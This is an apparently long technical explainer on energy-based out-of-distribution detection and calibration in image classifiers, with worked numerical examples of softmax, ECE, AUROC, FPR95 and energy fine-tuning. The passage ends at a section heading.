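# Energy scores for out-of-distribution detection and for calibrated probabilities in single neural networks

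## What do a classifier's probabilities mean, and when do they go wrong?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are layers of arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. For each input, the network returns a probability for every class. People use the largest probability to judge how far to trust the answer, and they treat a low value as a warning that the input may be unlike anything in the training data. Detecting such inputs is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). The energy score, a single number that summarises the network's raw class scores, is an alternative warning signal, and some researchers have also used it to correct the probabilities.

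### From raw scores to probabilities

Take a network with three classes: cat, dog and horse. For one photograph its last layer puts out 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. These raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any real number, and a set of logits need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit $z_k$ and dividing by the total:

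$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here the three exponentials are about 20.09, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 23.80, so the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The largest, 0.844, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The network predicts "cat", and the MSP is the confidence it assigns to that prediction.

The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class, averaged over the examples. The NLL is 0.17 if the photograph shows a cat, 2.17 if it shows a dog, and 3.17 if it shows a horse. Lower is better, and a confident mistake produces a large loss.

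Training with this loss can make a network's probabilities worse even as its labels improve, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still lower the NLL on those images by pushing the probabilities of the correct answers closer to 1. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network's test error fell from 29% to 27% over a stretch of training in which its test NLL got worse.

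Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits of the example become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. The prediction is still "cat", because dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest, so accuracy does not change. Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities, which approach one third each as $T$ grows, and temperatures below 1 sharpen them.

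We choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data, meaning labelled examples not used in training. Suppose ten held-out photographs all produce the logits 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse, and six of them show cats, three show dogs and one shows a horse. The average NLL is 1.07 at $T = 1$ and 0.91 at $T = 2$. The best temperature is about 2, where the softened probabilities are close to the true split of six, three and one.

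### Measuring calibration

A network is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with the rate at which it is right. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, in the illustration that Guo and colleagues use, 80 should be correct. A finite test set rarely holds many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so one has to group them. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Ten predictions in two bins are enough to do it by hand:

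| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.45 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.85 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.23, or 23 percentage points. Using 15 bins, Guo and colleagues found ECEs between 4 and 10 points for most of the networks they tested. Their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 16.53 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.26.

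The measured gap between confidence and accuracy depends on the choice of bins. If all ten predictions in the table go into a single bin, the average confidence is 0.69 and the accuracy is 0.50. The gap is only 19 points because slight underconfidence at the low end of the confidence range cancels part of the overconfidence at the high end.

A more serious weakness of ECE is that a useless forecast can have a perfect score, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. If cats, dogs and horses are equally common, a network that assigns each class a probability of one third for every photograph is right a third of the time, and its ECE is zero. Suppose a second network always assigns probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, in an order that depends on the photograph, and the classes given those probabilities are correct 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%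 of the time. Its ECE is also zero, although it is plainly the better network.

The Brier score distinguishes the two networks. For each prediction, it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, counting the true class as 1 and the others as 0. (Some authors then divide by the number of classes.) For the cat photograph above, this is 0.156² + 0.114² + 0.042², or about 0.04. Over many predictions, the network that always assigns one third to each class averages 0.67 and the informative one 0.27. NLL also distinguishes them, with averages of 1.10 and 0.52 respectively. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. But a single prediction that gives the true class a tiny probability can make NLL very large, while the Brier score is bounded and hardly reacts to rare events.

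The Brier score needs no bins and uses the probabilities of all classes, while ECE uses only the highest one. But the Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the network separates the classes, so a network with mediocre calibration can still score well. That is the reason to report it alongside ECE rather than in its place.

### Two kinds of unfamiliar input

So far the test images have come from the same source as the training images. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use "OOD" for two kinds of departure from that source. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images look different, as with a blurred dog or a mammogram from another make of scanner. The change of scanner is one of the natural shifts on which Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) measured calibration in *Where are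 we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* Under semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the classes on the list, such as a teapot shown to the cat-dog-horse network.

The softmax still has to distribute a total probability of 1 among cat, dog and horse, and the result is often a confident answer. Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022) give one reason in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions where every logit is a linear function of the input, plus a constant. The outermost regions extend to infinity. As an input moves further out along a straight line, the gaps between its logits generally grow in proportion to the distance, so the MSP rises towards 1. A fixed temperature only slows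 this rise. Pixel values have limits, so no actual photograph goes to infinity, but the argument shows that nothing in the architecture lowers confidence as inputs become stranger.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is still well defined under covariate shift, because "dog" is still the correct label for a blurred photo of a dog. But if a classifier has no teapot class, none of its labels is correct for a photo of a teapot, and researchers have defined ECE for such inputs in incompatible ways.

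Kim and Kwon count every answer on an OOD image as wrong, so lower confidence on these images is always better. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) applies the same rule in a calibration test with equal numbers of ID and OOD images. On OOD images alone, accuracy is then zero in every bin, so the ECE equals the average confidence. The ECE can't reach zero, because the largest of $K$ probabilities is at least $1/K$.

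Dey and colleagues instead define the correct output for an OOD input as the class prior, which is the frequency of each class in the training distribution. For balanced classes, this means equal probabilities. If we label OOD images at random from the $K$ known classes, any prediction is right with probability $1/K$, so a network that assigns $1/K$ to every class has an expected calibration error of zero.

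Papers do not always state which rule they follow, but readers can sometimes infer it from the results. *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty* (Willette, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports an ECE of 17.19 on unseen classes for a network that chooses among five. The network's confidence in its top choice cannot fall below 20%, so the ECE would be at least 20 if every answer counted as wrong. Some answers must therefore have counted as correct. On a two-class toy problem, the paper's baseline has an OOD ECE of 49.19, which is about what near-total confidence and 50% accuracy would produce.

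On purely OOD data, confidence is never below $1/K$, so in a large sample the two rules give errors that differ by exactly $1/K$ for the same set of predictions. For example, the three-class network's average confidence of 0.844 gives an error of 84 points if every answer counts as wrong and 51 points against random labels. The choice of rule doesn't change the ranking of methods, but it makes error levels hard to compare across papers, especially when there are few classes. The difference is 50 points for two classes and 0.1 points for a thousand.

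*Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) changes the task by adding an extra class for everything unfamiliar. A network can then classify an unfamiliar input such as a teapot correctly, and it should have high confidence in "none of these". Ovadia and colleagues do not compute an ECE on such inputs, reasoning that no true label exists, and instead show the distribution of confidences.

### Good detection is not good probability

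Detection needs only a score that tends to be higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed the MSP for this purpose in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and it remains the standard point of comparison. They measured success by the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The other common measure, FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of familiar inputs pass, and lower values are better.

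Suppose four familiar photographs have MSPs of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.80 and 0.50. There are eight ways to pair a familiar photograph with an unfamiliar one, and the familiar one has the higher MSP in seven of them, so the AUROC is 87.5%. For at least 95% of the familiar photographs to pass, all four must pass, so the threshold is 0.60. The unfamiliar photograph with an MSP of 0.80 also passes, so the FPR95 is 50%.

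If we average every probability vector with the uniform vector (one third for each class), the confidences shrink to 0.64, 0.62, 0.59 and 0.47 for the familiar photographs and to 0.57 and 0.42 for the unfamiliar ones. Their order stays the same, so the same seven pairs are ranked correctly. The threshold moves to 0.47, and the same photographs pass it. Any strictly increasing transformation $g$ of a score leaves AUROC and FPR95 unchanged, because $g(a) > g(b)$ exactly when $a > b$ and both metrics depend only on the order of the scores.

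The averaging does change calibration. If the network is right about three of the four familiar photographs, and both unfamiliar ones count as wrong, its accuracy over all six is 0.50. Its average confidence falls from 0.77 to 0.55 after the averaging, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 27 points to 5. On the four familiar photographs alone, the gap grows from 7.5 points to 17. The averaging therefore improves calibration on the mixture but worsens it on familiar data, while both detection measures stay the same.

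Real networks can also separate inputs well while giving poor probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, far too high for inputs that contain no digit. Yet the MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. So a higher AUROC does not show that a method's probabilities are trustworthy, and better probabilities need not improve detection.

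Temperature scaling is almost a pure change of scale, but with three or more classes the new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Two photographs with probabilities (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) have the same MSP, but at $T = 2$ their confidences are 0.52 and 0.46. The effect on detection is usually small. In one test by Kim and Kwon, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and pictures of textures as the unfamiliar data, temperature scaling raised the AUROC from 74.21% to 74.84%.

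### Calibration under growing shift

A temperature fitted on familiar images may not give calibrated probabilities on other images. Ovadia and colleagues tested this in 2019 on image, text and advertising data. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each to CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the corruption grew. Across the corrupted sets, the plain network had a median ECE of 12.7 points, and temperature scaling cut that to 4.9. But on the worst quarter of the sets, ECE was at least 28.8 points for the plain network and 18.0 with temperature scaling. On the advertising data, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7 points to 11.3.

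Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several independently trained networks, did best overall. On CIFAR-10 they had a median ECE of 3.7 points and an upper quartile of 11.0. Ten networks need ten times the computation and storage of one, although Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit from five. Monte Carlo dropout averages the results of repeated passes through a single network, with random parts switched off each time. It needs no extra storage but still needs extra computation, and in their CIFAR-10 tests it took 128 passes per image.

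Mukhoti (2023), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, says this burden is why ensembles are not widely used in real-life and mobile applications, and why interest has turned to deterministic networks. A deterministic network is a single network with fixed weights that processes each input in one forward pass, without sampling. It uses less memory and runs faster than an ensemble, which matters in a phone or a car. It already computes logits to make its prediction, so a measure of unfamiliarity that needs only the logits adds almost no computation.

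## How is the energy score computed, and what does it keep that softmax discards?

The softmax probabilities do not show how large the sum of the exponentials was. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the sum itself as the warning signal. The energy of an input $x$ with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ is minus its natural logarithm:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

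For the photograph with logits 3, 1 and 0, the exponentials add up to 23.80, so the energy is −3.17. Large logits give low energy. A detector treats low-energy inputs as familiar and flags those with energy above a threshold. Many papers report $-E(x)$ instead, so that higher values mean more familiar inputs. The general definition has a temperature inside the sum, which Liu and colleagues set to 1. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the free energy of a system from the energies of its possible states. Here each class is a state with energy $-z_k$.

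### Energy, confidence and the largest logit

The MSP has the same sum as its denominator, so taking logarithms gives an exact link between the two scores:

$$\log \text{MSP} = E(x) + z_{\max}$$

In the example, −3.17 + 3 = −0.17, which is the logarithm of 0.844. Liu and colleagues use this identity to explain why the MSP is the weaker signal. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher largest logit than unfamiliar ones, so adding the two cancels much of the difference.

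We can also write the identity as $-E(x) = z_{\max} - \log \text{MSP}$. The term $-\log \text{MSP}$ lies between zero and $\log K$, which is 1.10 for three classes and 6.91 for a thousand. It is close to zero when the network is confident, so the energy is then almost exactly minus the largest logit. Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the largest logit's share of $-E(x)$ in networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For ResNet-50, a common image network, the share was 97.6% on familiar images and 92.3% on unfamiliar ones. He, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*, replaced the log-sum-exp with the largest logit alone in language classifiers and found that this worked well.

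The small remaining term lowers the energy as the other logits approach the largest one. Logits of 4, 0 and 0 give an MSP of 0.965 and an energy of −4.04, while logits of 4, 4 and 4 give an MSP of 0.333 and an energy of −5.10. The second input therefore counts as more familiar, even though the network gives all three classes the same probability. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) notes that this term enters the energy and the MSP with opposite signs. Its experiments suggest that neither sign is right for every network, because whether familiar or unfamiliar inputs have the higher logits depends on the architecture and on the logit's rank.

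### The offset that softmax discards

Adding the same number $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, which cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities don't change. This property is called offset invariance. The energy doesn't have it, and falls by $c$. For example, logits of 4, 0 and 0 give the same softmax probabilities as logits of 14, 10 and 10, with an MSP of 0.965, but the energies are −4.04 and −14.04.

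*AutoTool* (2025) proves the converse, that two sets of logits with the same probabilities can differ only by a common offset. Softmax therefore discards only this offset, one number per input. The energy is enough to recover the logits from the probabilities, because $z_k = \log p_k - E(x)$. In the first example of this section, the cat logit is −0.17 + 3.17 = 3.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage of energy with two images given to a network trained on CIFAR-10. One is a CIFAR-10 photograph and the other comes from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The MSPs, 1.0 and 0.99, barely distinguish the images, while the energies are −11.19 and −7.11. By the identity above, the largest logits must be about 11.2 and 7.1, so they account for nearly all of the difference in energy.

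The published energies differ because one set of logits is more spread out than the other, so they do not show that the energy recovers an offset discarded by softmax. Logits of 4, −2 and −2 give an MSP of 0.995 and an energy of −4.00, while logits of 8, −4 and −4 give an MSP of 0.99999 and an energy of −8.00. Both sets average zero, so they have the same offset if we measure it by the average logit. The full list of probabilities still reflects the difference in spread, since the smaller probabilities are several hundred times smaller in the second set, but the MSP barely changes because it is already close to its maximum of 1.

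A rearrangement separates the two contributions. Averaging $z_k = \log p_k - E(x)$ over the classes gives

$$-E(x) = \bar{z} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. The sum on the right depends only on the softmax probabilities. If the average logit were the same for every input, energy would therefore contain nothing that the full set of probabilities does not. It could still rank inputs differently from the MSP. Logits of 5, 1 and −6 have a lower energy than 4, −2 and −2 (−5.02 against −4.00) but also a lower MSP (0.982 against 0.995), because the largest logit is higher but has a closer rival.

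There is some reason to expect the average logit to vary little. As *The Z-loss* (2016) notes, the gradients of the usual training loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so pressure to raise one logit is balanced by pressure to lower others. It follows that plain gradient descent does not change the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights, moves that sum towards zero. (Optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately, such as Adam, break this balance.)

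Evidence is mixed on whether the common offset that softmax discards helps detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) observed that familiar and unfamiliar images often have similar average logits, but that familiar images had a higher largest logit and lower remaining ones. Their main illustration uses CLIP, a model that matches images to text, rather than an ordinary classifier. They built a score from the gap between the largest logit and the average of the others. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change this gap, yet the score did better than energy in their tests. Much of the useful signal therefore seems to be in the spread of the logits.

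The offset appears to do harm on graphs, where the inputs are linked items such as papers that cite one another. In *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue that it drifts during training and produces extreme energies, which distort the scores of neighbouring items. They added two penalties to the training loss, one on variation in the sum of the logits and one on variation in their overall size. In one test, FPR95 was 26%, down from 73% with an earlier method that also averages energies over neighbours. They applied both penalties together, so the offset may account for only part of the gain.

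In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) describe a related problem in image classifiers. Some classes receive larger logits than others on familiar data, even when the evidence for the image is no stronger. An image assigned to such a class has low energy partly because of its class. They correct for this by subtracting each class's average logit, measured on familiar images, before computing the energy.

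### Energy as a measure of data density

The main theoretical argument for energy is that it indicates how common an input is. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to read a probability density over images from a classifier's logits. They call the result a joint energy-based model. It assigns each pair of an image $x$ and a label $y$ the density

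$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total over all images and labels equal to 1. Adding up over the labels gives the density of the image alone:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}{Z} = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}$$

Dividing $p(x, y)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives the ordinary softmax probability of $y$. Nobody can compute $Z$ for realistic images, but it is the same for all of them, so ranking images by energy would also rank them by density. On this reading, the CIFAR-10 photograph with energy −11.19 has about 59 times the density of the house number with energy −7.11. Liu and colleagues rely on this reading when they call energy scores "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

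The algebra is right, but it only tells us which density the logits would define. Neither the algebra nor ordinary training guarantees that this density resembles the real distribution of images. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding any function $g(x)$ of the input to every logit changes the energy to $E(x) - g(x)$ but leaves every probability and the loss on every example unchanged. Since $g$ can be any function, the loss is compatible with any density.

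Two choices of $g$ show how much the energy can vary. If $g(x) = E(x)$, the new logits are the log-probabilities, and every input has an energy of zero. If $g(x) = 2E(x)$, the new energy is $-E(x)$, so the ranking is reversed and an AUROC of 91% becomes 9%. The original network and these two shifted versions make identical predictions with identical confidence, so they have the same loss on any labelled data. In terms of optimisation, the loss has neither slope nor curvature in the direction of a common shift to the logits (*Weak-Driven Learning*, 2026).

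To train this "extra degree of freedom" in the logits, Grathwohl et al. added $\log p(x)$ to the training objective. Its gradient lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. To draw a sample, they start from random pixels and repeatedly adjust them in the direction that lowers the energy, adding a little noise at each step. He et al. also added a separate loss to train a density over text, by teaching the model to tell real sentences from generated ones.

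Liu and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with the joint model, which is trained to model the data density, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data. The ordinary classifier's energy had an AUROC of 91%, against 67% for the joint model's density. The joint model's own MSP, at 89%, also did better than its density. The comparison is not clean, because the networks differ in other ways and sampling during training is only approximate. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that ordinary energy detects unfamiliar inputs because it approximates the data density, since we would then expect the joint model's density to do better.

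Density may also be a poor detector even when a model is built to estimate it. Grathwohl and colleagues report an AUROC of 5% on the same pair of datasets for Glow, a generative model whose density can be computed exactly. Glow gave nearly all the house numbers a higher density than the photographs it was trained on.

Srinivas and Fleuret allow for a weaker version of the density view. They conjecture that ordinary training may unintentionally bring the implied density closer to the real one. Their reason is that the gradients of a classifier's logits with respect to the pixels have more recognisable structure than an arbitrary $g$ would produce. In their experiments, making the implied density fit the data better also made those gradients more structured. This is indirect evidence that the two densities align somewhat in practice, although nothing guarantees it.

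### Does ordinary training lower the energy of familiar inputs?

Liu and colleagues have a more specific argument for why energy should work without density training. The loss on one example with true class $y$ is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y - E(x)$$

Training lowers the loss by raising $z_y$, and the energy is close to $-z_y$ when the true class dominates the sum. They conclude that training lowers the energy of in-distribution data overall. But $-E(x)$ also appears in the loss. With $z_y$ held fixed, lowering the other logits reduces the loss and raises the energy. The net effect on the energy depends on which change is larger.

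The following check is an original calculation rather than a published result, and it treats the logits of one example as numbers that training can adjust directly. A gradient step of small size $\eta$ raises the true class's logit by $\eta(1 - p_y)$ and lowers every other logit by $\eta p_k$. The log-sum-exp responds to a small change in logit $k$ in proportion to $p_k$. Multiplying and adding up gives

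$$\Delta(-E) \approx \eta \left( p_y - \sum_{k} p_k^2 \right)$$

When the network ranks the true class first, the bracket cannot be negative. The sum of squares is an average of the probabilities weighted by themselves, so it cannot exceed the largest one, $p_y$. The energy therefore falls, unless all classes are tied, in which case it stays the same to first order.

On a misclassified example the energy can rise. For the photograph with probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the sum of squares is 0.727:

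| True class | $p_y$ | $p_y - \sum p_k^2$ | Energy after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.844 | +0.117 | falls |
| Dog | 0.114 | −0.613 | rises |
| Horse | 0.042 | −0.685 | rises |

The rise on a confident mistake is more than five times the fall on a correct answer. But a mistake can also lower the energy. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and the true class is the one with 0.35, the sum of squares is 0.345, which is just below 0.35, so the energy falls very slightly.

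These changes average to zero when the probabilities are right, which here means that 84.4% of the photographs with these logits show cats, 11.4% dogs and 4.2% horses. If only 60% show cats, 30% dogs and 10% horses, the network is overconfident and the average step raises the energy. Energy falls on average when the network is right more often than its confidence implies. This is normal late in training, when a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly but its average confidence on them is still below 1. Liu and colleagues' conclusion about training data is therefore usually correct, but it depends on the network fitting its training labels and does not follow from the form of the loss.

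The calculation doesn't account for all inputs sharing the same weights. A real training step changes those weights and so shifts the logits of every other image, including images of classes the network is never trained on. Lower energy on the training data helps detection only if the energy of unfamiliar inputs falls less, and the ordinary loss has no term for those inputs. In density training, by contrast, raising the density of some images must lower it for others.

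### Why unfamiliar inputs tend to have smaller logits

The difference between the two groups must therefore come from how networks respond to inputs they were not trained on. The last layer computes the logits from a list of numbers called features, and several studies have found that unfamiliar inputs produce small features. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) tracked the length (norm) of the feature vector while a network learned some of the CIFAR-10 classes and never saw the others. The norm grew much more for the known classes during training. Longer feature vectors lower the loss by making correct answers more confident, while inputs the network classifies with low confidence keep shorter vectors. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) similarly reports that the features of unfamiliar inputs cluster around a single point.

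Small features usually produce small logits. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) shows that the norm of the logits is roughly proportional to the norm of the features, apart from a small contribution from the biases, the constants a layer adds regardless of the input.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed explanation of why the features shrink. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, which training tunes to a limited set of directions in which the training data vary. An unfamiliar input lies more in other directions, where the matrix produces a smaller output. The signal therefore shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. In trained networks, the biases alone produced an output close to the best prediction possible without seeing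 the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class.

They tested this by rotating handwritten digits and adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. As the distortion grew, the signal in the later layers weakened, and a smaller share of it lay in the directions the weights respond to. Across eight image and text datasets, predictions moved closer to the constant prediction as the inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data. They also proved results that support the mechanism, but only for a simplified class of ReLU networks with two output classes. They cannot yet say exactly when the effect occurs, and it failed on adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. Most of their tests concern covariate shift, so the evidence for new classes rests more on studies like *Open-Set Recognition*.

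This effect can be present in the same network as the one Dey and colleagues argue for, in which confidence grows without limit far from the data, although the two seem contradictory. Their argument scales up one input along a straight line, whereas a rotated digit or a noisy photograph has different content within the same range of pixel values.

If the signal vanished and the biases were zero, all the logits would be zero and the energy would be $-\log K$, or −2.30 for ten classes. The house number in Liu and colleagues' example had an energy of −7.11, so its logits were smaller than those of the CIFAR-10 photograph but still far from zero, and its MSP was still 0.99. A partial loss of signal can therefore show up in the energy while the MSP stays near its maximum.

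In an ordinary classifier, then, energy mostly measures the size of the largest logit, which reflects how strongly an input activates the features that the network uses to recognise some class. In practice, unfamiliar inputs tend to activate these features less. There is a plausible mechanism for this, but there are also known exceptions. *COSTARR* (2025) discusses the "familiarity hypothesis", that scores based on logits reject an unknown input when it lacks familiar features but fail when it has unexpected ones. For example, a photograph with enough cat-like texture could have a low energy whatever else it contained.

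Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) extend this objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks need not learn what distinguishes either from a dog. If the dog shares the features that mark a truck, the network may confidently classify it as a truck. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with those of cats. Energy is computed from the same features, so it cannot recover a distinction missing from them.

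Even the direction of the effect depends on the model. *CURE-OOD* (2026) examines networks that predict how long patients will survive, using one logit for each time interval. Familiar patients tend to have strongly negative logits, and unfamiliar ones have logits closer to zero. As in image classifiers, the logits are smaller in magnitude for unfamiliar inputs, but because they are negative, their values are higher. Unfamiliar patients would therefore have lower energy than familiar ones, and the usual threshold would flag the familiar patients instead.

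## Does energy detect unfamiliar inputs better than softmax confidence?

Energy clearly outperformed the MSP in the experiments that introduced it, and it often still does on convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. On transformers, a newer design in which each patch of an image can use information from every other patch, the MSP usually has the higher AUROC. The size of the difference depends on the test images, how the network was trained and the metric.

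Liu and colleagues trained a convolutional network, WideResNet, on CIFAR-10 and tested it against six other image collections: textures, the SVHN house numbers and four sets of scenes. Replacing the MSP with energy required no retraining and cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the same replacement cut the average from 80.41% to 73.60%.

AUROC improved less, rising from 90.90% to 91.88% on CIFAR-10. It fell on two of the six collections, from 88.50% to 85.22% on textures and from 91.89% to 90.96% on house numbers, even though FPR95 improved on both, from 59.28% to 52.79% on textures and from 48.49% to 35.59% on house numbers.

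### How FPR95 and AUROC can disagree

FPR95 measures a detector's performance at one threshold, while AUROC summarizes it across all thresholds. Suppose two scores, A and B, each rank 20 familiar and 10 unfamiliar images. Under A, five unfamiliar images rank just above the two lowest familiar ones, and the other five rank below every familiar one. Under B, two unfamiliar images rank above every familiar one, and the other eight rank below them all.

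| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images that pass when 95% of familiar ones pass (FPR95) | 50% | 20% |
| AUROC | 95% | 80% |
| Familiar images flagged when at least 95% of unfamiliar ones are flagged | 10% | 100% |

Score B has the better FPR95 because only two unfamiliar images pass the threshold. But those two outrank all 20 familiar images, so score B puts 40 of the 200 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 10 for score A.

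Energy behaved somewhat like score B on textures. The AUROC equals 100% minus the false positive rate averaged over all familiar pass rates from 0% to 100%. That average is 11.5% for the MSP and 14.8% for energy. Fewer textures passed under energy than under the MSP at a 95% familiar pass rate, so more must have passed at stricter settings. Some textures therefore had lower energy than many CIFAR-10 photographs.

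Some papers report the last row of the table as FPR95. Gursoy and Mansard explain that the evaluator in OpenOOD, a widely used collection of detection tests and code, treats the unfamiliar images as the positive class. Its FPR95 is the share of familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. A few unfamiliar images that look very familiar can make a score do much worse on this version. Using it can reverse the ranking of two detectors, as it does here, so FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable.

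### Training the network to separate the energies

Liu and colleagues also tried adding a term for unfamiliar inputs to the loss, which requires outlier data. They took theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. They then trained the finished network for ten more passes through the CIFAR data, with 0.1 times the following penalty added to the usual loss:

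$$L_{\text{energy}} = \text{mean}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \text{mean}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\big]$$

The penalty is zero for a familiar image with energy below $m_{\text{in}}$ and for an outlier with energy above $m_{\text{out}}$. With $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, the CIFAR-10 photograph from the previous section, with energy −11.19, would incur a penalty of 11.81², or about 139. The house number, with energy −7.11, would incur 2.11², or about 4.5, if it were used as an outlier. $m_{\text{in}}$ must be lower than $m_{\text{out}}$ for the penalty to separate the two groups. The paper lists its candidate values the other way round, which looks like a mistake, since the penalty would then allow both groups to have the same energy.

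They also tried a single margin on the difference between the two energies. The difference stayed stable but the energies did not, so they kept the two separate targets. These targets constrain the common offset of the logits, which the ordinary loss leaves free. The network can therefore meet them partly by shifting all the logits of an image together, without changing any class probability. Accuracy changed little, with test error falling from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 and rising from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100.

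Outlier Exposure, a 2019 method by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, trains the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on outlier data. With the same outlier images and training settings, energy fine-tuning reached a lower average FPR95 than Outlier Exposure on both CIFAR-10 (3.32% versus 8.53%) and CIFAR-100 (47.55% versus 58.10%). But on CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure also achieved most of the improvement over the untuned energy score (33.01%), so access to outliers mattered more there than the choice of loss.

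That makes the choice of outliers important. Liang and colleagues report that a network trained on CIFAR-10 with Outlier Exposure had an AUROC of 99.25% against Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, compared with 88.87% for the MSP of an ordinary network. Against handwritten digits, its AUROC was lower than the ordinary network's, at 90.63% compared with 92.63%. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that suitable outliers are scarce in medical and industrial imaging, and that large outlier collections often contain familiar classes. They instead alter training images, for example by rotating or edge-filtering them, and train the network to give the altered images higher energy than the originals. After ten extra passes of training, they report detection as good as or better than that of earlier leading methods.

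### Repeating the comparison on CIFAR-10

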